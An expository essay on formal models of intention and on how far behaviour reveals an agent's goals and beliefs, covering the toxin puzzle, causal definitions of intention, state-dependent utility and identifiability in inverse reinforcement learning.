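Van Hees and Roy treat intentions as a way to break such ties. In their model, an agent has intended results and plans, possibly incomplete, for bringing them about. It must be possible to carry out all the plans together, and doing so must guarantee one of the intended results. The agent also can't adopt a complete plan if another has a higher expected utility. They show that exactly one complete plan then fits all the agent's intentions and maximises expected utility. For the labourer, utility narrows the choice to the river and the road,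 and his intention selects the river.

A theorist could try to record this choice by adding 0.1 to the utility of every history in which he walks by the river. The new function would correctly predict Monday's walk but misrepresent the labourer's preferences. Suppose a friend asks him to post a letter on the road, a favour worth 0.05 to him. The new function implies that he would refuse, but a man who had picked the river arbitrarily would probably agree. He might still refuse because he didn't want the bother of reconsidering, but that wouldn't show a preference for the river.

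### A million dollars for an intention

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines an eccentric billionaire who shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, which will be in your account hours before the time for drinking it. The rules forbid tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention.

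Suppose the money has a utility of 100 for you and the illness has a utility of −10. Intending to drink the toxin and then drinking it is worth 90, intending to drink it but not drinking it is worth 100, and doing neither is worth 0. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, so drinking could only make things worse, and you can already see this tonight. A chapter in *Rational Commitment and Social Justice* (1998) observes that if you foresee having no reason to drink, it will be difficult to intend to.

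According to *Just Imagine* (2023), Kavka concluded that people can't always intend what they want to intend. He had first raised the puzzle for deterrence, where the intention is conditional, such as to retaliate if attacked. In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele (1992) notes that most commentators discussed which intentions are rational, but he thinks the puzzle also raises questions about what intending is.

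The puzzle is a problem for utility functions over histories because the billionaire pays for an intention, which is neither an action nor an observation. Two people could do and see the same things until midnight, and only the one who intended to drink would get the money. The standard framework can't represent a billionaire who responds to the agent's plans, because its observations depend only on the history and the agent's actions. A utility function can give a high score to histories in which the money arrives, but this shows only that the agent wants the money, not whether it intends to drink the toxin.

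### Putting intentions into the history

An obvious reply is to count forming an intention as an action. A history could then begin "form the intention to drink, receive the money, leave the toxin", and a utility function could score it.

In Van Hees and Roy's decision tree for the puzzle, you first choose whether to form the intention to drink the toxin and later choose whether to drink it. The path with the highest utility is to form the intention, take the money and not drink. But if that is your plan, you don't intend to drink. They therefore require that any plan that includes forming an intention to do something also includes doing it. In the toxin case, you can't both meet this requirement and maximise utility. They prove that for any decision tree where the agent can form an intention and later choose whether to act on it, some payoffs produce the same conflict.

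The requirement separates forming an intention from silently reciting "I will drink it". A utility function can score a history entry labelled "forms the intention to drink", but the label is accurate only if the entry is suitably connected to the agent's plans. The neighbour would also have to know what someone intended before she could record it in the history.

In another version of the reply, doing what you planned is worth an extra 15 to you. Drinking the toxin as planned is then worth 105, compared with 100 for taking the money and not drinking. You have a reason to drink the toxin tomorrow, so tonight you can sincerely intend to drink it.

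This describes someone who takes great pride in keeping to plans well, but most people follow a plan because it is useful. If the labourer plans to fetch a key and then finds the gate open, he feels no loss in leaving the key. With the extra 15, fetching it would often still have the higher utility. The theorist could withhold the 15 whenever a plan had become pointless, but would then need a full account of when people should reconsider their plans. The history would also still need to record which plan the labourer had made.

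In *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025), an agent with a "utilitarian intention" stays committed only while its utility doesn't fall below a certain limit. In the toxin case, someone with a limit of 80 would drink, since that leaves her with 90, and someone with a limit of 95 would give up the plan. Both could have the same utility function, so the function doesn't determine the limit.

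### Payoffs that depend on intentions

People sometimes care about the intention with which someone acted. Van Hees and Roy point out that a court might be more likely to prosecute Terror Bomber for war crimes than to prosecute Strategic Bomber. They therefore assign payoffs to pairs of a history and the plan the agent was following. Two pilots who drop the same bombs can then get different payoffs because one of them would have stayed at home if the school had been empty. This represents the difference only by making the plan a separate input, so the result is no longer a utility function over histories in the ordinary sense.

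*Bayesian Games with Intentions* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2016) makes a similar change to game theory. In a standard Bayesian game, players can be uncertain about facts and about one another's beliefs. For example, a student may prefer guessing an answer to passing, unless she thinks a classmate knows the answer and would see her get it wrong. The model can represent this preference because the classmate's belief is about a fact. It can't represent a player's wish to surprise her opponent, because that depends on what the opponent expects her to do, and the model's possible states of the world don't include what she will do.

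Bjorndahl and colleagues solve this by giving each player an intended strategy as well as an actual one. Other players can have beliefs about what she intends, and her utility can depend on those beliefs. In an equilibrium, everyone does what they intended to do and nobody would gain by doing something else.

In one of their examples, a man chooses whether to be bold or timid. He would rather be timid, unless he thinks his friends expect him to be bold. Let *q* be his estimate of the probability his friends assign to his being bold. His utility is 2 − *q* if he is bold and 3(1 − *q*) if he is timid. If everyone knows that he intends to be bold, *q* is 1, so boldness gives him 1 and timidity gives him 0. If everyone knows that he intends to be timid, *q* is 0, so timidity gives him 3 and boldness gives him 2. He therefore has no reason to depart from either intention once he has it. Since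 the same utility function is compatible with both intentions, an observer who knew only the function couldn't tell which he had.

Some games of this kind have no equilibrium. Suppose a player wants to do something that her opponent is certain she won't do, and the opponent always knows what she intends. Whatever she intends, she would do better by doing something else. The toxin puzzle is similar, because once the person has the money, he does better by not doing what he intended.

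### Options that a planner ignores

Plans also save people from thinking everything through again. In *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents*, Roy represents this by removing options before the agent compares them. Suppose the labourer intends to earn the foreman's wage on Friday. He has a 90% chance of earning it if he pumps all day, a 60% chance if he leaves at noon for a fair, and no chance if he takes a job on the coast. If he ignores every option with less than an 80% chance, only pumping all day is left. With a cut-off of zero, he would consider all three, as decision theory normally assumes.

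A theorist could get the same choice without removing any options, by moving the fair and the coast to the bottom of the labourer's ranking. Roy rejects this because the labourer would still be choosing from the full set of options, which the plan was supposed to reduce. A utility function ranks options but doesn't show which ones an agent considers. Roy also notes that once the plan removes some options, the usual theorem may no longer guarantee a utility function, because its continuity condition requires gambles that the agent now ignores.

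Roy then builds a second utility function from the plan itself. It gives 1 to every intended result and 0 to everything else, so an option's expected utility is the probability that it will bring about something the agent intends. In this narrow sense, a utility function can encode an intended result. But this function is separate from the one that represents the agent's preferences, and the two can rank options differently. The job on the coast may pay twice as much and still score 0 because it isn't what the labourer planned. To prove that the second function represents the agent's choices, Roy also has to assume that plans for different circumstances fit together very neatly, and he doubts that all agents' plans do.

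Roy thinks that ideal agents don't need the second function, because they could work out the best response to every eventuality in advance. He and van Hees argue that the intentions of such agents usually amount to complete plans of action. People have limited time and memory, so their intentions serve a purpose that a ranking of results doesn't capture.

### Utility with a causal model

The bombers differ in their beliefs about causes, so a natural step is to add those beliefs to the utility function, but this may not be enough. Under the philosopher Antony Duff's 1990 definition, as reported in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025), someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want the result, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A utility function represents what the person wants, and a causal model,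 which describes which variables affect which and how, can represent the belief. Acting *because* of the belief is harder to represent.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses interventions to test whether an agent acted in order to bring about a result. The theorist fixes the result at whatever the action would have made it, regardless of what the agent does, and asks whether a different action would now be at least as good for the agent. If so, the result was the agent's reason for choosing the action.

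This simple test fails when an agent has two reasons, either of which would have been enough. Suppose Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Each death adds 50 to his utility, and planting the bomb subtracts 1. Louis would still plant the bomb if one of them were going to die anyway, because it would kill the other. The test therefore implies that he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by letting the theorist fix several results together. If both deaths are guaranteed, Louis gets 100 from doing nothing and 99 from planting the bomb, so he would no longer plant it, and the test implies that he intends both deaths. They also require that no smaller set of results would have been enough. Otherwise, the theorist could add any side effect to the set and count it as intended.

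The answer depends on which alternatives the theorist compares with the action. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man chooses between two jobs that pay the same. The pay adds 5 to his utility and the effort of working subtracts 1. The first job would also impress his girlfriend, which adds 3, and the second would please his parents, which adds 2. He takes the first job, for a total utility of 7.

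If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. Not working would be worth only 5 if he got the money anyway and only 3 if she were impressed anyway, but 8 if both were guaranteed. If the alternative is the second job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would earn the money in either job and the second would be worth 9 if she were impressed anyway. This is reasonable, since "Why did you take a job?" and "Why did you take that job?" can have different answers, but it means that the theorist has to choose which question to ask.

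### The garage fire

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention and corrects a problem with it. Under that definition, an agent intends the best outcome that it thinks is possible. This correctly implies that a surgeon who loses a patient was trying to save him. But the best outcome may be one that the agent can't influence. Suppose a program chooses videos to maximise someone's viewing time, and the viewer sometimes falls asleep with the app running. If viewing time is highest when the viewer falls asleep, the definition implies that the program intends this to happen, even though nothing it shows affects whether the viewer falls asleep.

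Ward and colleagues fix particular outcomes in particular circumstances instead. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes a set of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π′ for which:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

E[U] is expected utility. The left-hand side is what the agent expects from its own policy, and the right-hand side is what it would expect from the alternative if Y were guaranteed. Y must also be minimal, meaning the inequality fails if the theorist fixes fewer outcomes or fixes them in fewer circumstances. If a larger set meets both conditions, the agent intentionally causes each outcome in it. The definition is subjective because the utilities, probabilities and causal model are all the agent's own.

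Ward and colleagues illustrate side effects with Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance money has a value of 10 to him, the loss of the garage −1, and the loss of the car 0, so burning the garage is worth 9 overall. The table shows what not burning it would be worth if certain outcomes were guaranteed.

| Guaranteed outcomes | Utility of not burning | At least as good as burning? |
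|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| The car's destruction | 0 | No |
| The insurance payout | 10 | Yes |
| Both | 10 | Yes |

Bob would rather leave the garage standing if the payout were guaranteed, so he intends to collect the insurance. Guaranteeing the car's destruction wouldn't change his mind. Guaranteeing both outcomes would, but the payout alone is enough, so the set containing both isn't minimal. The loss of the car is therefore a foreseen side effect.

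The definition also gives sensible results if Bob dislikes Alice. Suppose her losing the car is worth 0.5 to him. Burning the garage is then worth 9.5, and he would still prefer not to burn it if the payout were guaranteed, because that would be worth 10. So he is pleased that the car is destroyed but doesn't intend to destroy it. If her loss is worth 5 to him, burning is worth 14. Not burning is worth only 10 with the payout guaranteed and 5 with the car's destruction guaranteed, but 15 with both. So he intends both, which seems right, because he would have burned the garage just to destroy the car.

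The bombers can now have different intentions with the same utility function. Terror Bomber believes that the children's deaths would bring victory however they happened. If the deaths were guaranteed, staying on the ground would be worth 10 to him and flying would be worth 9, so he intends them. Strategic Bomber believes that the deaths make no difference to the war. If they were guaranteed, staying on the ground would be worth 0 to him, so he doesn't intend them. He does intend to destroy the plant, because he would stay at home if it were going to blow up anyway. Terror Bomber gives the deaths themselves no utility, but he intends them as his means to victory, which fits Anscombe's view that a person must intend the means he chooses.

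Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in its own causal model, its decision causes the outcome and the outcome affects something it values. In Strategic Bomber's model, the deaths have no effect on victory, so he can't intend them. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses Ward and colleagues' definition of intention so that accidentally misleading someone doesn't count as deception.

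The definition doesn't require the agent to expect success. Under it, someone who buys a lottery ticket for the prize and wins has intentionally caused the win, however poor her chances. Van Hees and Roy's model implies she can't have intended to win, because no plan of hers could guarantee it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that in such cases it is more natural to say she hoped to win.

### Limits of the causal definitions

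*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) still calls consensus on a formal definition of intention an open problem, and notes that well-known textbook authors described the search for one as the road to hell. Ward and colleagues' definition is a partial answer because it covers the intention with which an agent acts but explicitly leaves out intentions for the future.

The definition also covers only one decision, though this can be the choice of a whole policy. Ward and colleagues suggest that choosing a policy commits the agent to its later decisions. But the toxin puzzle arises because you can decide again tomorrow, so a model in which you choose only once, tonight, assumes the commitment that needs explaining. The definition also doesn't explain why the labourer's choice of the river settles anything. If the alternative is the equally good road, the inequality holds before the theorist has fixed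 any outcome, so there is no result he chose the river to bring about.

A utility function also adds up everything an agent cares about, including things that don't move him to act. Suppose the labourer loathes the chiefs, and values his wages at 10, their deaths at 10 and the effort of pumping at −1. Pumping is worth 19. Going home would be worth 10 if only his wages or only their deaths were guaranteed, and 20 if both were. He would go home only in the second case, so he intends both under the definition. Davidson thought such a man might be pumping only for his wages, with his hatred playing no part. The causal model describes how the man thinks the world works, not how his desires produce his actions, so it can't represent the difference between acting on both desires and acting on one.

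Davidson's climber, who is so unnerved by the thought of letting go that he lets go, raises a related difficulty. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended only if the agent had at least one other option, and they argue that the climber had none when his grip loosened. Their definition correctly implies that he didn't let go intentionally, but to apply it the theorist has to know that he couldn't have held on. The definition doesn't explain how to tell this from a case in which he chose to let go.

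The requirement of minimality sometimes excludes too much. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a student studies in order to get good grades and a job. Each adds 10 to her utility, studying subtracts 1, and good grades lead to the job, so studying is worth 19. If good grades were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 20, because the job would follow. Guaranteeing the grades is therefore enough to stop her studying, so under the definition she doesn't intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the answer they want by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, and assigning the 10 to that instead of to the grades. The sense of accomplishment can be guaranteed without guaranteeing the job, so the smallest set that would stop her studying can include both. Ward and colleagues' condition gives the same results in this case. Whether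 the student counts as intending to get the job thus depends on how much detail the model includes, even when her reasons are the same.

### How finely to describe what someone intends

The choice of variables matters most when an agent intends something very close to a harm. Philosophers call this the closeness problem. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. Pulling a lever would send it down a side track that loops back to the main track. A man is standing on the side track, and his body would stop the trolley before it reached the five. Does someone who pulls the lever intend to kill him?

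Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that two reasonable models give different answers about whether the woman pulling the lever intends the man's death. In the first, the collision has two separate effects, killing the man and stopping the trolley. If his death were guaranteed in some other way, she would still pull the lever to save the five, so she intends the trolley to hit him but doesn't intend his death. The second model leaves out the collision and treats his death as what stops the trolley. If his death were guaranteed, the five would be safe even if she didn't pull the lever, so she intends to kill him.

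The plotter at the pump could use the first kind of model as an excuse. Saying that he only needed the chiefs to stop governing would fail if they stop governing because they die, since their deaths are then his means. But he could say that he only needed their hearts to stop, which would end their government and, as a side effect, kill them. In a model with those variables, he doesn't intend anyone's death. Few people would accept this excuse, but it has the same structure as the first trolley model.

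Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the model without the collision is appropriate if the person can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. This makes the answer depend on how the agent thinks, as a theory of intention probably should. But it also oddly implies that medical experience can change whether a poisoner intends to kill. A doctor who has restarted stopped hearts can easily imagine a heart stopping without a death, so she could poison the chiefs without intending to kill them. A plotter with no medical training might be unable to imagine this, and so might count as intending to kill them.

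*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that a person can intend one thing without intending another that is logically equivalent to it. For instance, a hunter may intend to trap a rabbit without intending to trap its undetached parts, which he may never have thought about. A utility function over histories can't distinguish the two, because they occur in exactly the same histories. A causal model can't either, whatever its variables, because no intervention could make him trap the rabbit but not its parts. If the hunter intends only one of them, the difference lies in how he thinks about what he is doing.

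## How far choices leave goals and beliefs open

To apply a causal definition of intention to the man at the pump, the neighbour needs to know his utilities and his beliefs about what causes what. She can't see either, so she has to infer them from his choices. Quine and Kripke argued that behaviour can't settle what a speaker's words mean. Economists and computer scientists have proved more exact results about goals and beliefs, some of which hold even when the observer knows everything an agent would choose.

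### Odds and stakes

Bets are a common way to measure beliefs. Suppose the neighbour wants to know whether the labourer expects the people in the house to die. She offers him a choice between £10 if they die and £10 if they live, and he doesn't mind which he takes. It seems to follow that he thinks they are as likely to die as to live.

But if they die, he will be out of work, and £10 may then matter more to him than it would if he still had wages. The table gives two descriptions of him.

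| Description | What happens | Probability | Utility of £10 | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | They die | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| First | They live | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Second | They die | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Second | They live | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The products are all equal, so both descriptions predict that he won't mind which bet he takes. But in the second, he thinks the household will probably live. Bets for other sums wouldn't show which description is right either, provided the second doubles every utility he would get if they die and multiplies every utility he would get if they live by two-thirds.

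Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. A "state" here is one of the ways an uncertain matter might turn out. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a general recipe for rival descriptions. If p(s) is the original probability of a state, choose any other probability q(s) that isn't zero, and multiply the utilities in that state by p(s)/q(s). Then:

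q(s) × [p(s)/q(s) × u] = p(s) × u

The new probability cancels out, so infinitely many descriptions fit the same choices.

The statistician Leonard Savage's axioms give each person a single set of probabilities, which would rule this out, but only if an outcome is worth the same in every state. Baccelli points out that choices can't confirm this condition, since someone who fits the second description satisfies the axioms too. Ramsey's method has the same weakness, since it assumes that the horse is worth as much to the man on heads as on tails. That assumption is safe for a coin toss, but the horse's worth to him may depend on whether the people he pumps for die.

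Whether a choice reflects a person's goals or their beliefs can matter in practice. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, describes a government that wants more people to wear seat belts. A better design would help if people don't wear the belts because they are uncomfortable, but people who believe that only reckless drivers have accidents need information instead. Similarly, someone may buy health insurance because they expect to be injured, or because they dread injury even though they think it unlikely.

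One remedy is to ask the person what they would choose under imaginary odds, though this means trusting their answer. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) derives both probabilities and utilities by requiring a person's actual preferences to be consistent with those they would have if the states had specified hypothetical probabilities. Suppose the neighbour asks the labourer to imagine that the household has a 50% chance of dying. The first description implies that he still won't mind which bet he takes. The second implies that he will prefer the bet that pays £10 if they die, which is now worth 1 to him compared with 1/3 for the other bet.

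Choices alone can sometimes single out one description if the agent can influence which state comes about. Suppose that under some other bet the labourer would gain so much from the household's survival that he would quietly warn them. In the first description, this lowers the probability of their deaths from 1/2 to 1/5. The second description has to keep its multipliers of 2 and 2/3, so the probability would have to be 1/10 for their deaths and 6/5 for their survival. It fails because a probability can't be more than 1. Baccelli proves that if the odds vary in enough independent ways, only one description fits the choices. The proof assumes that exerting this influence is no more of a burden to the agent in one case than in another, and that the multipliers don't depend on which bet he has taken.

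Mononen shows that the problem also often disappears for people who don't maximise expected utility. An extremely cautious person who judges every option by its worst case will buy health insurance until being injured with the payout is as good as being healthy after paying the premium, so the purchase reveals how outcomes in the two states compare. Mononen therefore calls the failure under expected utility a "knife-edge case". Baccelli is less optimistic because the problem remains for people who do maximise expected utility, and because what an observer recovers from cautious people's choices may mix their beliefs with their dislike of uncertainty.

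These results are mainly about beliefs. In both descriptions the labourer wants the £10 and doesn't want to kill anyone, but we can't tell from his bets whether he foresees the deaths.

### Many rewards for one policy

Now suppose the neighbour and the labourer both understand how the yard works, so she knows what he believes. She also knows that he always does what is best by his own standards. Computer scientists call the task of recovering an agent's rewards from its behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) set out to describe every reward function for which an observed policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that a reward of zero for everything is always one of them. Similarly, a utility function that scores all histories equally fits any agent.

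Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a clear margin. This excludes the zero reward, but the agent's real reward function may not favour its policy so clearly.

A less obvious ambiguity comes from what researchers call potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analysed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give every state *s* any number you like, Φ(s), called its potential. Then add this amount to the reward for each step, using the formula in the course notes *Inverse RL*:

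F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here *s* and *s′* are the states before and after the step, *a* is the action, and γ is the discount on later rewards. With no discount (γ = 1), the potential works like height on a hill. The agent gains reward by going up and loses the same amount by coming down, so the total extra reward depends only on where it starts and ends.

Suppose a path on the left of the gate leads to the pump and a path on the right leads home. The second column of rewards below comes from giving the pump a potential of 10 and everywhere else 0.

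| Step | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left path to the pump | 0 | 10 |
| Pump, then finish for the day | 10 | 0 |
| Rest at the pump, then finish for the day | 0 | −10 |
| Take the right path home | 3 | 3 |

In both accounts, walking to the pump and working gives a total of 10, walking there and resting gives 0, and going home gives 3. The labourer therefore goes to the pump and works. In the first account, he walks there to earn his wages. In the second, he walks there because he enjoys the walk, then works because he can't bear to be idle at the pump.

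So the two accounts differ on his intention in walking, even though they assign the same total utility to every complete history. A neighbour who discovered his exact utility function over histories still wouldn't know which account was true, because she couldn't tell which steps he values for themselves and which he takes for the sake of something later.

Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from rescaling, potential shaping is the only change of this kind that preserves the best policy in every environment. In a single environment, many other changes also preserve it. For instance, the labourer would act the same if his wages were worth 11 to him instead of 10.

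An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about its preferences than one that never does. In the earlier inverse planning example, a noisily rational labourer with β = 0.5 pumped with a probability of about 0.95. If the neighbour knew β, she could use this probability to calculate the gap of 5.8 between his expected utilities for pumping and for going home. If his wages were worth 11, the probability would rise to about 0.97. But if she didn't know β, she couldn't tell strong preferences with many mistakes from weak preferences with few.

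An agent's mistakes don't reveal potential shaping, because shaping doesn't change the gap between any two options. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour in a known environment identifies a noisily rational agent's rewards only up to a potential for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to more general sets of states and actions, and adds that behaviour also does not determine the rewards for anything with zero probability.

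### The same agent in several environments

The neighbour could learn more by watching the labourer somewhere else. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh divided the ambiguity in rewards into two parts in 2016, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. One part comes from adding a constant to the reward or changing its scale, which doesn't affect what the agent prefers. An observer can remove the other part by watching the agent behave optimally in environments that cover every way actions might lead from one state to another.

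Suppose the owner rebuilds the walls so that the left path leads home and the right path leads to the pump. A man who only wants his wages will now go right, for a total of 10 instead of 3, while a man who enjoys the left path itself will go left, for a total of 13 instead of 0. An observer can therefore tell them apart after one morning. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing a noisily rational agent in sufficiently different environments can identify its rewards up to a constant. Any remaining ambiguity may not matter for prediction. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that enough variation between environments guarantees that what an observer learns will carry over to a new one.

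But rebuilding the walls helps only if the neighbour can assume that the man's reward is tied to the left path. Perhaps he gets the 10 for *arriving at the pump*, whichever path he takes. He would then go right, like the man who wants wages, and she could not tell the two apart however the paths were arranged. As with utility functions over histories, she has to decide in advance what he might care about.

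She also has to assume that his goals stay the same and that he knows about the walls. If nobody has told him about them, he may go left expecting to reach the pump, and she may conclude that he loves the path. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring what travellers want from the routes they take, warns that a learned reward can include the effects of beliefs and constraints when the model leaves out something relevant. If the river path floods after rain and the records don't include rainfall, the learned reward may be lower for rivers, as if people disliked them.

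In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish two problems. With partial identifiability, the observer's assumptions are right but several reward functions fit. With misspecification, her assumptions about how the agent chooses are wrong, so a single reward function may fit well and still be false. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they had noted that the standard assumptions are wrong in most applications, and looked for the exact conditions under which each model can tolerate errors. For a single choice, a wrong value of β does little harm, because it only rescales the inferred gap in utility. A mistake about the agent's options is worse. If the foreman has locked the gate, the labourer's staying at the pump isn't evidence that he prefers it to going home.

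Some researchers no longer try to recover the exact rewards. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a leader and a follower who responds to the leader's policy, and looks for rewards that would make the follower respond approximately as it does under its true rewards. Even this can be impossible if the observer sees only one fixed pair of policies. Where such rewards can be found, they might be enough for a foreman who wants to know how the labourer will react to a new rule, but they wouldn't be enough for a court trying to establish the labourer's aims, because people with different aims can respond in the same way.

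### If the agent may be irrational

So far the neighbour has known how the labourer turns his goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann studied what happens when an observer doesn't know this. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, and p is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the person if p(R) is the policy they follow.

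Here are four pairs that fit the labourer's choice between pumping for wages and going home.

| What he wants | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Wages are worth 10 and home is worth 3 | Takes the highest | Pumps |
| Wages are worth −10 and home is worth −3 | Takes the lowest | Pumps |
| Everything is worth 0 | Pumps whatever he wants | Pumps |
| Pumping is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0 | Takes the highest | Pumps |

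The second man hates wages and always does what is worst for him. In general, if p and R fit someone's behaviour, so do the reverse planner and −R. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that any reward function fits any policy when combined with a suitable planner. This is because a planner that ignores rewards, like the one in the third row, produces the same behaviour with every reward function.

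Observing the labourer in more environments doesn't help. If the owner switches the paths, the man who wants wages goes right to get the best outcome, and the man who hates them goes right to get the worst. This makes the problem harder than potential shaping, which an observer can sometimes resolve by changing the environment.

Someone who made this mistake while trying to help him could harm him. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "regret" for how far a policy falls short of the best one for a given reward function. They cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that if a helper can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its regret for at least one of them will be at least half the maximum possible.

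### Why the simplest account may be wrong

The obvious response is that a man who wants wages is a simpler hypothesis than one who hates them and always chooses badly. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using the length of the shortest computer program that produces each pair. They argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits the labourer can produce his policy, since a program only has to apply the planner to the rewards. This takes very little extra code.
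2. Given his policy, a little more code produces a pair in which he wants nothing and follows that policy anyway.
3. So this pair is nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits him.
4. Reversing both the planner and the rewards also takes very little code, so the man who hates wages is about as simple as the man who wants them.

This limits what the neighbour can learn from comparing program lengths. Earlier, a 32-line program that planned for wages was shorter than a 200-line list of what the labourer does. But someone who thinks the labourer wants nothing can replace the list with the same 32 lines, which calculate his policy, and add a line saying that he follows it whatever he wants. The sensible account, that he wants wages, is still shorter, but only by about a line.

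A critic could reply that those 32 lines still contain a plan for getting wages, even if, according to the last line, he doesn't want any. This is a reason to look at how a program produces its output as well as at the program's length. But the reply doesn't help with the reversed account, which also has a plan and a goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that a sensible account of a real person is *more* complex than the strange ones, because it has to specify how much of each decision comes from bias. In one study they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to separate wants from biases in every such case, and the person's policy doesn't do this. People also disagree about what counts as bias. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky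 found that participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This evidence makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it.

All of this depends on the programming language, as Fernandez's test for goals did. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the sensible account is the shortest in some languages, such as one that uses the single symbol "0" to stand for it. They therefore consider only languages in which operations such as applying a planner or reversing a sign are short. Nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable, but this restriction is modest, and most ordinary languages probably satisfy it. Choosing a language because it makes the sensible account short would be assuming the answer.

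### Assumptions about people

An observer can do better by making assumptions about how people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. If the smoker who says she wants to quit made only random mistakes, she would be very unlikely to make the same one twenty times a day, so an observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that she prefers to smoke. An observer who allows for a bias towards immediate rewards can also consider that she wants to quit but finds each cigarette hard to resist. If she paid someone today to take away tomorrow's cigarettes, that would support the second explanation.

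Another method learns the planner from data, starting with a noisily rational one and adjusting it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call this promising. It avoids listing every bias in advance, but it still has to assume from the start that people are close to rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these "normative" because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which goals are likely. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions that they couldn't have learned from observing behaviour alone. Lewis's constraints of charity and rationalisation are examples of normative assumptions.

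The concept of intention may also rule out some interpretations of behaviour. On Bratman's account, someone who intends to avoid being paid will look for ways to avoid it. A man who instead sought payment every day, without ever correcting himself, would hardly count as having that intention. This rules out the reversed labourer but not every rival interpretation. The smoker might intend to quit and keep failing, or she might not intend to quit, and neither possibility is bizarre.

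Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that a policy underdetermines an agent's goals. There could still be a fact about what the labourer wants, because something in his brain might make one of the four rows true.

### Predicting a competent agent somewhere new

An observer who knows an agent's goal, and knows that the agent pursues it competently, may still be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for agents that choose using a causal model of the world. They assume that the observer sees the agent's decisions, the outcomes and the resulting utility. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the results of each of its possible decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

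In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. A patient's recovery also depends on blood pressure. The AI now has to treat patients who take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to a level that only 40% of the original patients had. Will it choose A or B?

The table shows two causal models that the AI might have. Each fifth of the patients responds differently, but nobody can see which fifth a patient belongs to. In each pair, the first number is the result of treatment A and the second is the result of B. A 1 means recovery and a 0 means no recovery.

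| Group | Already has that blood pressure? | Without the second drug | With it, first model | With it, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | No | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | No | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | No | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models make the same predictions for patients who aren't taking the second drug, so an AI with either model would choose B for them, and no amount of data from these patients could show which model the AI has. For patients who are taking the second drug, an AI with the first model would still choose B, while an AI with the second would switch to A.

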